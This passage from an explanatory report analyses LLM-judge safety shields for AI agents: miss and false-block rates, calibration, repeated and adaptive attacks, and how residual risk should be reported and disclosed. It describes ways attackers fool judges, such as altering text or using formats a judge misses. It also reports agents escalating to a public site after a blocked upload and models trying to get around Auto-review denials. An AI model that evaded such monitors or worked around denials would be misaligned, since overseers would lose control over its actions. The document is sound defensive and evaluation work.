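How far the two policies can differ depends on the fixed rules around the judge. In the policies that Tiffany and colleagues generate, a judge can only narrow what the fixed rules already allow. In one example, a user asks the agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. The fixed rules require the agent to read the file first and then allow one email to Alice's address, and a judge checks whether the email is a faithful summary. An attacker who fools the judge can send Alice a false summary but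 can't email anyone else.

Other shields rely on the judge for much more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model judges risky actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, and the judge decides on almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests. If an attacker fools this judge, little else limits the commands the agent can run, unless users have added their own restrictions.

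### Misses and false blocks

A judge's miss rate is the share of violating actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it stops. In Ray's model, the judge gives each proposal a risk score, and the shield blocks any proposal that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks.

Anthropic's judge makes this trade-off in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and can let them through.

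| Judge | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles both miss rates. The 17% is also imprecise. If it stands for nine misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission.

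Miss rates also depend on which actions the evaluator tests. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge missed 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. It missed 12% of attacks from the safety company Apollo Research before Anthropic strengthened it, and 7% afterward. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

An independent stress test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher miss rates. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 versions of four maintenance tasks, which varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. By the study's labels, the shield should have blocked 142 of the agent's 253 actions, but it let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%). The judge saw 91 of the 142 and missed 64 (70.3%).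 The other 51 never reached the judge, so a better judge would not have stopped them. Another language model produced the labels, with some human checking, so they may also contain errors.

### The best any rule can do with the same information

Suppose a judge gives each proposed email a high, medium or low score, with these frequencies:

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of legitimate emails | Ratio |
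|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Medium | 25% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Low | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

Blocking only high scores gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 10%. Blocking medium scores as well lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 40%. An operator who will accept a 15% miss rate can block every high score and a random 60% of the medium ones, which gives a false-block rate of 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 28%.

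No other rule based on these scores can keep misses to 15% with fewer false blocks. This follows from a result Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, which shows that the best rule blocks the evidence with the highest likelihood ratio first and randomises at the boundary if necessary. Ray writes roc(β) for the lowest false-block rate achievable with a miss rate of at most β. These values form the frontier, and no rewording or wrapper that uses the same information can get below it.

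More information can lower the frontier and never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular language model may use it badly. Anthropic's judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it perform worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's request. Leaving out tool results also keeps attackers' text away from the judge, but it removes the evidence needed to check whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up.

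A judge's accuracy on one kind of violation may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify harmful content, at its single fixed setting. On 60 hand-picked agent actions, it missed 15% of violations and falsely blocked 9% of legitimate actions. On AgentDojo's instructions, it missed 46% of violations and falsely blocked 10% of legitimate instructions.

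### A guarantee that blocking everything can satisfy

Ray's calibration procedure sets a threshold that limits the risk of a violation. Let δ be the acceptable probability of at least one violation in a task, and H the maximum number of actions in the task.

1. Collect n examples of violations and have the judge score them.
2. Calculate k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down.
3. Block every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest example. If k is 0, block everything.

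Like the *G-CARB* bound, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, here between the example violations and future ones. A new violation is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold is at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than δ / H, so the total risk over H actions is at most δ. This bound holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher risk.

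With 99 examples, one action and a 5% target, k is 5. For a task of 20 actions, the same target allows only 0.25% per action, and k is 0, so the operator needs at least 399 examples before the procedure permits anything. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the target by 20, so 19 tasks can be enough, but those tasks must be exchangeable with future ones.

A shield can meet any target for missed violations by blocking everything. In Ray's test on AgentDojo, the attack goals served as the violations. Each half of the data had only 17 or 18 of them, and at a 5% target all 23 judges ended up blocking everything. At a 10% target, a shield using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the data were too sparse to rule out a rate as high as 26.4%.

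*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) states the same exchangeability condition for the general method, conformal risk control, which can also limit other bounded losses, such as excess cost. The condition can fail even without an attack. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered medical and mathematical questions according to a model's scores to make 16 difficult test settings. Standard conformal risk control exceeded its target in four of them and took no action in nine.

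### Repeated attempts

Misses compound over actions just as failures do over tasks. If every proposal is a violation and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss in H attempts is:

**R = 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ**

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 17% | 84.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

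An agent that only occasionally makes mistakes poses a lower risk. If 5% of its proposals are violations and the judge misses 1% of those, the chance that it misses at least one violation in 100 proposals is about 4.9%.

Capping denials helps by limiting the number of attempts. Auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. With a 17% miss rate and independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20.

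The risk from an adaptive attacker can be higher than these figures, because the attacker chooses the attempts instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the judge misses 1% of the violating emails in a test because it never recognises one unusual format for account numbers. An attacker who knows this can use that format every time, starting with the first attempt, and the same judge, at the same threshold, will miss 100% of these emails. The formula can also overstate the risk, because a judge that always gives the same answer to the same text will block an identical email on all 100 attempts if it blocks the first.

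*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows a milder version of this effect. One defence with a single fixed threshold exceeded a 2% limit on violations, with rates of 3.6% to 6.5%, when the attacker selected the least detectable successful injections. Setting a calibrated threshold for each field of the tool call kept the rate at 0.0%. That attacker only chose among existing injections, so an attacker who designs new ones for the calibrated shield might still succeed.

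Static attacks can make a judge look more robust than it is, as they did with the undefended GPT-5 Mini. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model. Even with auto mode off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, which is weaker evidence than 720 separate attacks. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger later demonstrated attacks that worked in three or four of five runs against one of these models in auto mode.

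### When the attacker changes what the judge sees

Ray's robustness theorem covers an attacker who knows the judge and its threshold and can alter the text the judge reads, within a stated limit. The action itself stays the same. The robustness margin η is the largest increase in the miss rate, at any threshold, that such alterations can cause. If the operator calibrated the shield on ordinary violations, the risk over a task satisfies:

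**risk of a violation ≤ δ + H × η** (and never more than 100%)

With a 5% target, ten actions and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is 25%. A margin of 10 points raises the bound to 100%, so the calibration guarantees nothing.

An operator who knows the margin can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, δ / H − η. In the same example, the target per action starts at 0.5%, so a margin of 0.2 percentage points lowers it to 0.3%, which causes more false blocks. If the margin is 0.5 points or more, the procedure has to block everything.

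To see how large the margin might be, Ray chose one short change in advance, applied it to the text of all 35 AgentDojo violations, and kept the threshold at 0.5. Misses clearly increased for eight of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The table shows some of these eight judges and the three whose changes could be due to chance.

| Judge | Missed, original text | Missed, altered text |
|---|---|---|
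| Nova Pro | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.6% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The last two judges missed fewer violations after the alteration, but this doesn't show that they are robust. In a separate test on 25 violations that Opus 4.5 normally caught, Ray chose the best of several alterations, and the miss rate rose by 28 percentage points.

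An experiment like this gives only a lower bound on the margin, because another alteration might work better, but the theorem requires an upper bound. Ray lists how to establish an upper bound from data as an open problem, so operators using a judge that interprets meaning do not yet have a verified margin to put into the formula.

A second judge helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. When two judges each miss 10% of violations and the shield blocks whatever either one flags, the pair misses 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same violations. On 34 selected attack goals, the best of 12 alterations raised two judges' miss rates by 45 and 64 percentage points, and still raised the pair's miss rate by 41 points.

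### When a block changes the next proposal

All these miss rates come from scoring a fixed set of proposals. In use, a block changes what the agent does next. Tiffany and colleagues' shield shows the agent which argument failed which check, along with the check's code. This can help an agent correct an honest mistake, but a hijacked agent receives the same information. An obstacle can also lead an agent to propose something worse. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which the judge blocked.

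Ray proves that data collected without the shield may not reveal this effect. Suppose two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a judge gives every proposal the same score. Half of each agent's first proposals are violations. After a block, agent A proposes only legitimate actions, while half of agent B's new proposals are violations. To prevent every violation, the shield must block A once and B twice. On average, that stops 0.5 legitimate actions for A and 1.0 for B. An evaluator could not tell the agents apart from their unshielded logs, however many they collected.

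Ray also ran 389 pairs of user task and attack goal with and without each of two shields. With the strict shield, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but five succeeded that had failed without it. With the lenient shield, the numbers were 29 and 22, a net reduction of seven. Counting only the 29 attacks that the lenient shield stopped would have made it look about four times as effective as it was.

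Ray attributes the new successes to blocks that sent the agent down a different path. Some may be due to chance, since two unshielded runs of the same 389 pairs produced 45 and 38 successful attacks. Repeating the unshielded run several times would show how many outcomes change without any blocks.

Gemma-2-9B, another of Ray's judges, also did well on fixed examples but not in a running agent. It had one of the better records on the AgentDojo instructions. In the agent's banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but cut successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%. Feedback may not be the only reason for the difference, because the fixed examples were instructions and the running shield judged tool calls.

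### Assuming failure or measuring error

One way to treat the judge in a residual-risk analysis is to assume that every semantic check gives the attacker's preferred answer, as Tiffany and colleagues do. The permitted language then contains every trace the fixed rules allow. If none of these traces causes the named harm, that conclusion holds against adaptive attackers and still holds if the judge is replaced, as long as the judge can only narrow what the fixed rules allow.

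This assumption is nearly useless for a shield like auto mode, because under it the agent could run almost any command. It also covers only harmful actions the judge misses, so attacks that make the judge block legitimate work need a separate test.

The other way is to use a measured error rate. This suits honest mistakes, because an overeager agent isn't searching for commands the judge will miss. A rate from recent sessions is a reasonable forecast as long as the agent and its tasks stay similar. Measured rates can also show whether a judge improves on the alternative. In Anthropic's study, the judge stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers stopped only 13.6%. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, but the gap is large. Against an adaptive attacker, however, a measured miss rate is only a lower bound on the worst case.

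Suppose Ray's assistant can propose at most 20 emails a day to unapproved recipients, each of at most 1,000 characters, and its judge misses 1% of violations in a test. If the judge misses every violation, up to 20,000 characters of private data can leave each day. If a hijacked agent fills all 20 emails with private data and the emails resemble the test cases, the expected loss is 200 characters a day. Halving the miss rate would halve only the expected loss, while halving the daily email limit would also halve the maximum.

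## How residual risk should be reported

An operator deciding whether to run the email assistant needs to know the expected leak, the maximum leak, and the assumptions behind both, and often depends on someone else's report for them. The closest official guidance on such reports was written for chatbots that refuse dangerous requests, so it needs some adapting.

### Five steps from the UK AI Security Institute

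The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a process for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also offers a template that turns the principles into concrete questions. The last column of the table adapts each step to a shield and is not part of the institute's guidance.

| Step | What the institute recommends | What changes for a shield over actions |
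|---|---|---|
| State the requirements | Say what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they face and what the developer assumes | The requirement names an effect, such as money lost, and the attacker may be a stranger whose text the agent reads |
| Plan the safeguards | List those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers off the system and those that maintain the other two | Banning accounts does little, because someone who plants a document needs no account |
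| Document the evidence | Collect red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and involve third parties | Analysis of the rules can also prove that some goals are unreachable |
| Plan regular reassessment | Test again as new attacks appear | A new tool or a higher cap matters more than a new attack text, except where the shield relies on a judge |
| Decide whether this is enough | Justify the conclusion, let third parties criticise it and consider publishing a redacted version | The justification can include a worst-case figure |

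The first step changes most. The institute's example requirement is that users must not be able to carry out cyberattacks with the model. There the user is the adversary, and the model can prevent the harm by refusing. With a payments assistant, the user is the victim, and refusing every transfer would make the assistant useless. Its requirement therefore needs a numerical limit, such as "no more than $2,000 a day leaves the account against the user's wishes".

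### From test results to a deployment decision

Test results alone don't determine whether a developer should deploy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks which measurements of a safeguard should count, and what threshold they should meet for a given level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one detailed answer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer argues that novices can't use its AI assistant to cause large-scale harm above a threshold T.

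Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer tests account bans separately, by telling red-team members when they would have lost an account and adding the time a real attacker would need to get another.

The next step converts time into harm. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The annual risk is:

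**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Safeguards lower R by increasing the time it takes to reach a given chance of success. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use ten a week, so the project takes six weeks without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards 60 times takes another 14 weeks, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after 20 weeks, and many novices will have given up by then. The assistant's contribution to risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

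The developer deploys only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T, keeps testing afterwards, and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the risk approaches T. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T, so a response within a month would have been fast enough.

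This argument depends on how long an attack takes, so it doesn't apply directly to a shield. An attacker who controls the payments assistant can make a permitted transfer in seconds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

With a shield, caps can do the job that delay does in their model. If the operator notices a theft and revokes the assistant's access within three days, a $2,000 daily cap limits the loss to $8,000, since three days can touch four calendar dates. A safety case for the assistant could look like this:

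- **Main claim:** Unintended payments will not exceed $60,000 in any 30 calendar days.
- **No other route:** Every transfer passes through the shield. The evidence is a review of network permissions and attempts to reach the bank another way.
- **The limit holds:** The shield allows at most $2,000 a day. The evidence is the rule itself and a test with simultaneous transfers.
- **The limit stays:** Nobody can raise the cap without a new analysis. The evidence is a record of who can edit the policy.

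The third claim is mostly arithmetic and doesn't require estimating the attacker's skill or patience. The second and fourth claims are more likely to fail, so an auditor should spend most of the time on those two.

### What the report should contain

1. **The policy version, and what the shield cannot see.** A result applies to one set of rules. The reader also needs to know which relevant facts the rules can't use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a security design for agents that manage servers, includes harmful but policy-compliant actions in its list of residual risks. Its example is a server restart that the policy allows but that is still a mistake. The list also warns that policies spread across several tools can drift apart, so the report should record the version of each one.
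2. **The attacker's knowledge, attempts and horizon.** In Jain and colleagues' contests, the success rate rose steeply with extra rounds, so a rate means little without the number of attempts behind it.
3. **Named harms, with units.** *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, defines data leakage as unauthorised disclosure or transfer of listed kinds of information through a response, log, file or external channel. A definition like this helps two people classify the same trace in the same way. A report should add an amount, such as the number of customer records.
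4. **The attack traces found.** For each one, the report should identify the rule that allowed it or the rule that was missing. The operator can then replay the trace after every policy change.
5. **Goals shown to be unreachable, and the argument for each.** The argument tells the reader whether the result will outlast a change in the agent's data.
6. **Goals that a search failed to reach.** These need a separate list, because a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists. The result also depends on who searched. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people did better than the automated search.
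7. **The worst-case harm, where the evaluator can compute it.** Where nothing limits the harm, the report should say "no limit found", since a reader could take a blank for zero.
8. **The false blocks that bought this limit.** If the shield has an adjustable threshold, the report should give the whole curve of damage against false alarms instead of one favourable point.
9. **The assumptions.** *AgentS4D* states that it leaves out colluding attackers and poisoned training data, for example, so a reader worried about either knows to look elsewhere.
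10. **Events that require a new analysis.** The UK AI Security Institute gives new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to test a model again. For a shield, the list should also include changes to the policy, the tools and any model that acts as a judge.

The report also has to define "residual risk", because evaluators use the term differently. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, calculates it as:

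**residual risk = risky runs that still end in a policy violation ÷ all risky runs**

*LatentRiskBench* gives this figure for each type of risk, alongside the share of harmless runs in which the guardrail blocked, rewrote or escalated an action. Reporting both is good practice, but the formula for the first counts only policy violations, so it would not count the $900 theft that Ray's rules permit.

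### A sample report

This sample covers the payments assistant with 20 approved payees and its two daily caps. The limits, worst cases and blocked payment come from the earlier examples. The version number, dates, test results and false blocks on email are fictional.

| Item | Payments assistant, policy version 14, 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules | Pay only the 20 approved payees, at most $500 each and $2,000 in total per day. Send no private data to unapproved recipients, and at most 20 emails of 1,000 characters to them per day. Send nothing after the user revokes access. |
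| What the shield cannot see | Whether the user owes a payment, and who controls a payee's account |
| Attacker | Chooses every action the agent proposes. Knows the rules, caps and current totals. Has unlimited attempts for 30 days. |
| Worst case, money | $60,000 in unintended payments over 30 calendar days, or $62,000 if the period starts at noon. An attacker who controls one payee gains at most $15,000 over 30 calendar days. |
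| Worst case, data | 20,000 characters a day to unapproved recipients if the judge always fails. The judge missed 1% of violations in a test with fixed examples. |
| Attacks found | Four payments of $500 to approved payees, none of them owed. The shield allowed all four because no rule checks for a debt. |
| Shown unreachable | Payment to anyone off the list, because the shield controls the only route to the bank and rejects all other payees |
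| Not reached by search | Persuading the user, through the assistant's replies, to approve an attacker's account. Two testers and an automated search failed in three days. Success could raise the attacker's gain but not the user's maximum loss. |
| False blocks | 1 of 40 payments in a typical month, when five $450 bills fall due together. 6 of 300 harmless emails. |
| Not covered | Unpaid bills, private data sent to approved recipients, and leaks through the choice or order of actions |
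| Assumptions | The shield's clock is correct. The agent cannot edit the policy or the payee list. The user recovers no money. |
| Analyse again if | Anyone changes a cap, a tool or the judge, a second agent starts using the account, or a payment has no explanation |
| Cheaper alternative | A cap of $12,000 in any 30 days would lower the worst case to $12,000, with no further false blocks in a typical month |
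| Who accepts the risk | The account holder, until 1 April 2027 |

The report shows the size of the loss next to the cost of reducing it, which makes it obvious that the account holder should ask why the policy doesn't already include the $12,000 cap.

### How an average hides a severe action

Suppose the evaluator had tested the same assistant with 200 attacks and reported only the success rate. In 196 of them, the attacker asks for a payment to a stranger or an amount above the cap. In the other four, the attacker asks for $500 for an approved payee whom the user doesn't owe. Even if the agent obeys every request, the shield blocks the 196 and allows the four, so the success rate is 2%. But an attacker who knows the rules would use only the kind that works, and could cost the user the full $60,000 in 30 days.

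*EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which develops defences tailored to particular models and tasks, more usefully breaks down its results by type of risk. With the defence in place, 105 of 1,050 attacks on the DTap benchmark still succeeded, an average of 10%. Five of the 53 types of risk accounted for 54 of those successes, and three types showed no measured reduction. An operator mainly concerned with one of those three types gets no demonstrated benefit from this defence, whatever the average.

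The breakdown also shows that some of the zeros are weak evidence of protection. No attacks succeeded for 28 types, but for seven of those, none had succeeded without the defence either. The number of attacks per type ranged from five to 90. If the true success rate were 45%, five independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time. With 90 attacks, a true rate of only 3.3% would give the same chance of no successes. A report should therefore print the number of attempts next to every zero.

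### What developers published in 2026

When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of prompt injection through outside content. In OpenAI's automated tests, attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time on average. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, about 40 times higher. Repetition explains only part of the gap, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% would give about 3.1%. The rest probably comes from harder attacks or different scenarios.

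Neither figure is a forecast. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the previous model's 3.77% in OpenAI's tests measures success across test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

The Astra card also has a table of harm by type, from tests in simulated workplaces. These tests used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to lead the agent into mistakes. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which instructs the model to ask the user before certain actions. The table below shows four of the card's eight rows.

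| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was twice its overall rate of 18.8%, so the overall rate would have badly misled a company that planned to let it make payments. For Astra, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions but not data exfiltration. Even this table gives no amounts, so an unwanted $5 purchase counts as much as a $50,000 transfer.

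According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack results by the setting in which the agent works, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards are on. In one coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface without the extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

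The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, and that the success rate in a Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. Comparing that rate with Astra's 8.5% is fair only if both companies used the same attacks and comparable safeguards.

These results cover several items on the list above, including the number of attempts and, in OpenAI's workplace tests, the kinds of harm. OpenAI's sections on prompt injection and workplace behaviour don't give the size of any loss, the permitted traces behind it, goals shown to be unreachable, a worst case, or the legitimate work lost to caution. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because the tests measure a model's behaviour and OpenAI can't calculate a customer's worst case without knowing the customer's tools and caps.

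That excuse is weaker when the developer also supplies the shield. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a shield called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands. The Astra card reports that when Auto-review denied a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs and Astra in none. These rates are useful, but they don't measure how much damage an agent could do with the commands Auto-review allows.

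### The dispute over publication

One reason to publish residual risks in detail is that the people who manage them need the information. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that AI developers should document how robust their guardrails are and tell companies that build on their models how uncertain it is that the assessments apply elsewhere. If a bank knows that a shield can't determine whether a customer owes a payment, it can add its own check. Auditors need the traces to confirm the evaluator's claims, and developers of similar shields can look for the same gap in their own rules.

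Publishing the policy can raise the expected harm, but it can't raise the worst-case figure if the evaluator already assumed that the attacker knows the policy. A published trace saves attackers the work of finding one and allows less skilled people to try. Most of the attack sequences that Jain and colleagues replayed against the original model worked again. A trace that passes fixed rules should succeed more often, because it keeps working until the rules or the shield's state change.

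Security researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. But a permitted harm may never be fixed, and so might never be published, because the rule that would stop it could block too much legitimate work.

On balance, the case for publishing the kinds of harm, their maximum size and what the shield can't detect is strong, while the case for publishing working traces is the weakest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) similarly discloses that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

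### Different readers, different details

Tiered disclosure gives each group of readers the detail it needs. For a shield, the tiers might be:

| Reader | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Named harms, the assumed attacker, worst-case ranges, false blocks and the date of the analysis | Exact thresholds and traces |
| Customer | The full sample report above, with the customer's own caps and payees | Traces that would work against other customers |
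| Auditor | The complete policy, all traces and a test copy of the shield | Customers' live data |

The boundary between the public and customers is the weakest, since an attacker can become a customer by buying a subscription. A developer should assume that anything in the customer tier will reach attackers eventually. Auditors create a different risk, because a collection of working attacks is itself worth stealing. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, published a matrix that relates the type of access an outside evaluator receives to the risks it creates. Smart Thinking summarises the recommended precautions, which include giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time.

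Redaction also makes a report harder to trust. A developer can give the same reason for removing a dangerous detail as for removing an embarrassing one, and the public can't tell which was removed. An auditor who has read the full version could help by publicly confirming that the summary omits no harm above a stated size. This works only if the developer can't choose an auditor for being lenient.

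### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under NIST's Risk Management Framework for US federal agencies, a senior official called the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk of running a system is acceptable. The official can get advice from staff and contractors but can't delegate the decision to them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a similar practice in safety-critical industries. Developers document what they did to reduce each residual risk, and a "risk owner" or duty holder then accepts what remains or spends more on reducing it. The paper argues that AI developers already do this implicitly when they publish system cards or release models.

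Implicit acceptance doesn't suit a shield, because several parties share control. The developer may choose the judge and the operator may set the caps, but the user loses the money. A developer that publishes an 8.5% attack success rate has disclosed the risk, but it can't accept the loss on a customer's behalf. Whoever accepts the risk should have the authority to lower the caps or switch the agent off, and should answer to the people who would bear the loss.

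Asking a person to approve each action doesn't settle who owns the risk. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that approval steps cause delays and that reviewers get tired of them. A tired reviewer may approve a fraudulent payment, so the report should include this possible safeguard failure in the residual risk.

Acceptance also needs an amount and an expiry date. If the account holder accepts a worst case of $60,000 over 30 days and the operator later raises the daily cap from $2,000 to $5,000, the worst case becomes $150,000, and the operator needs the account holder's agreement again.
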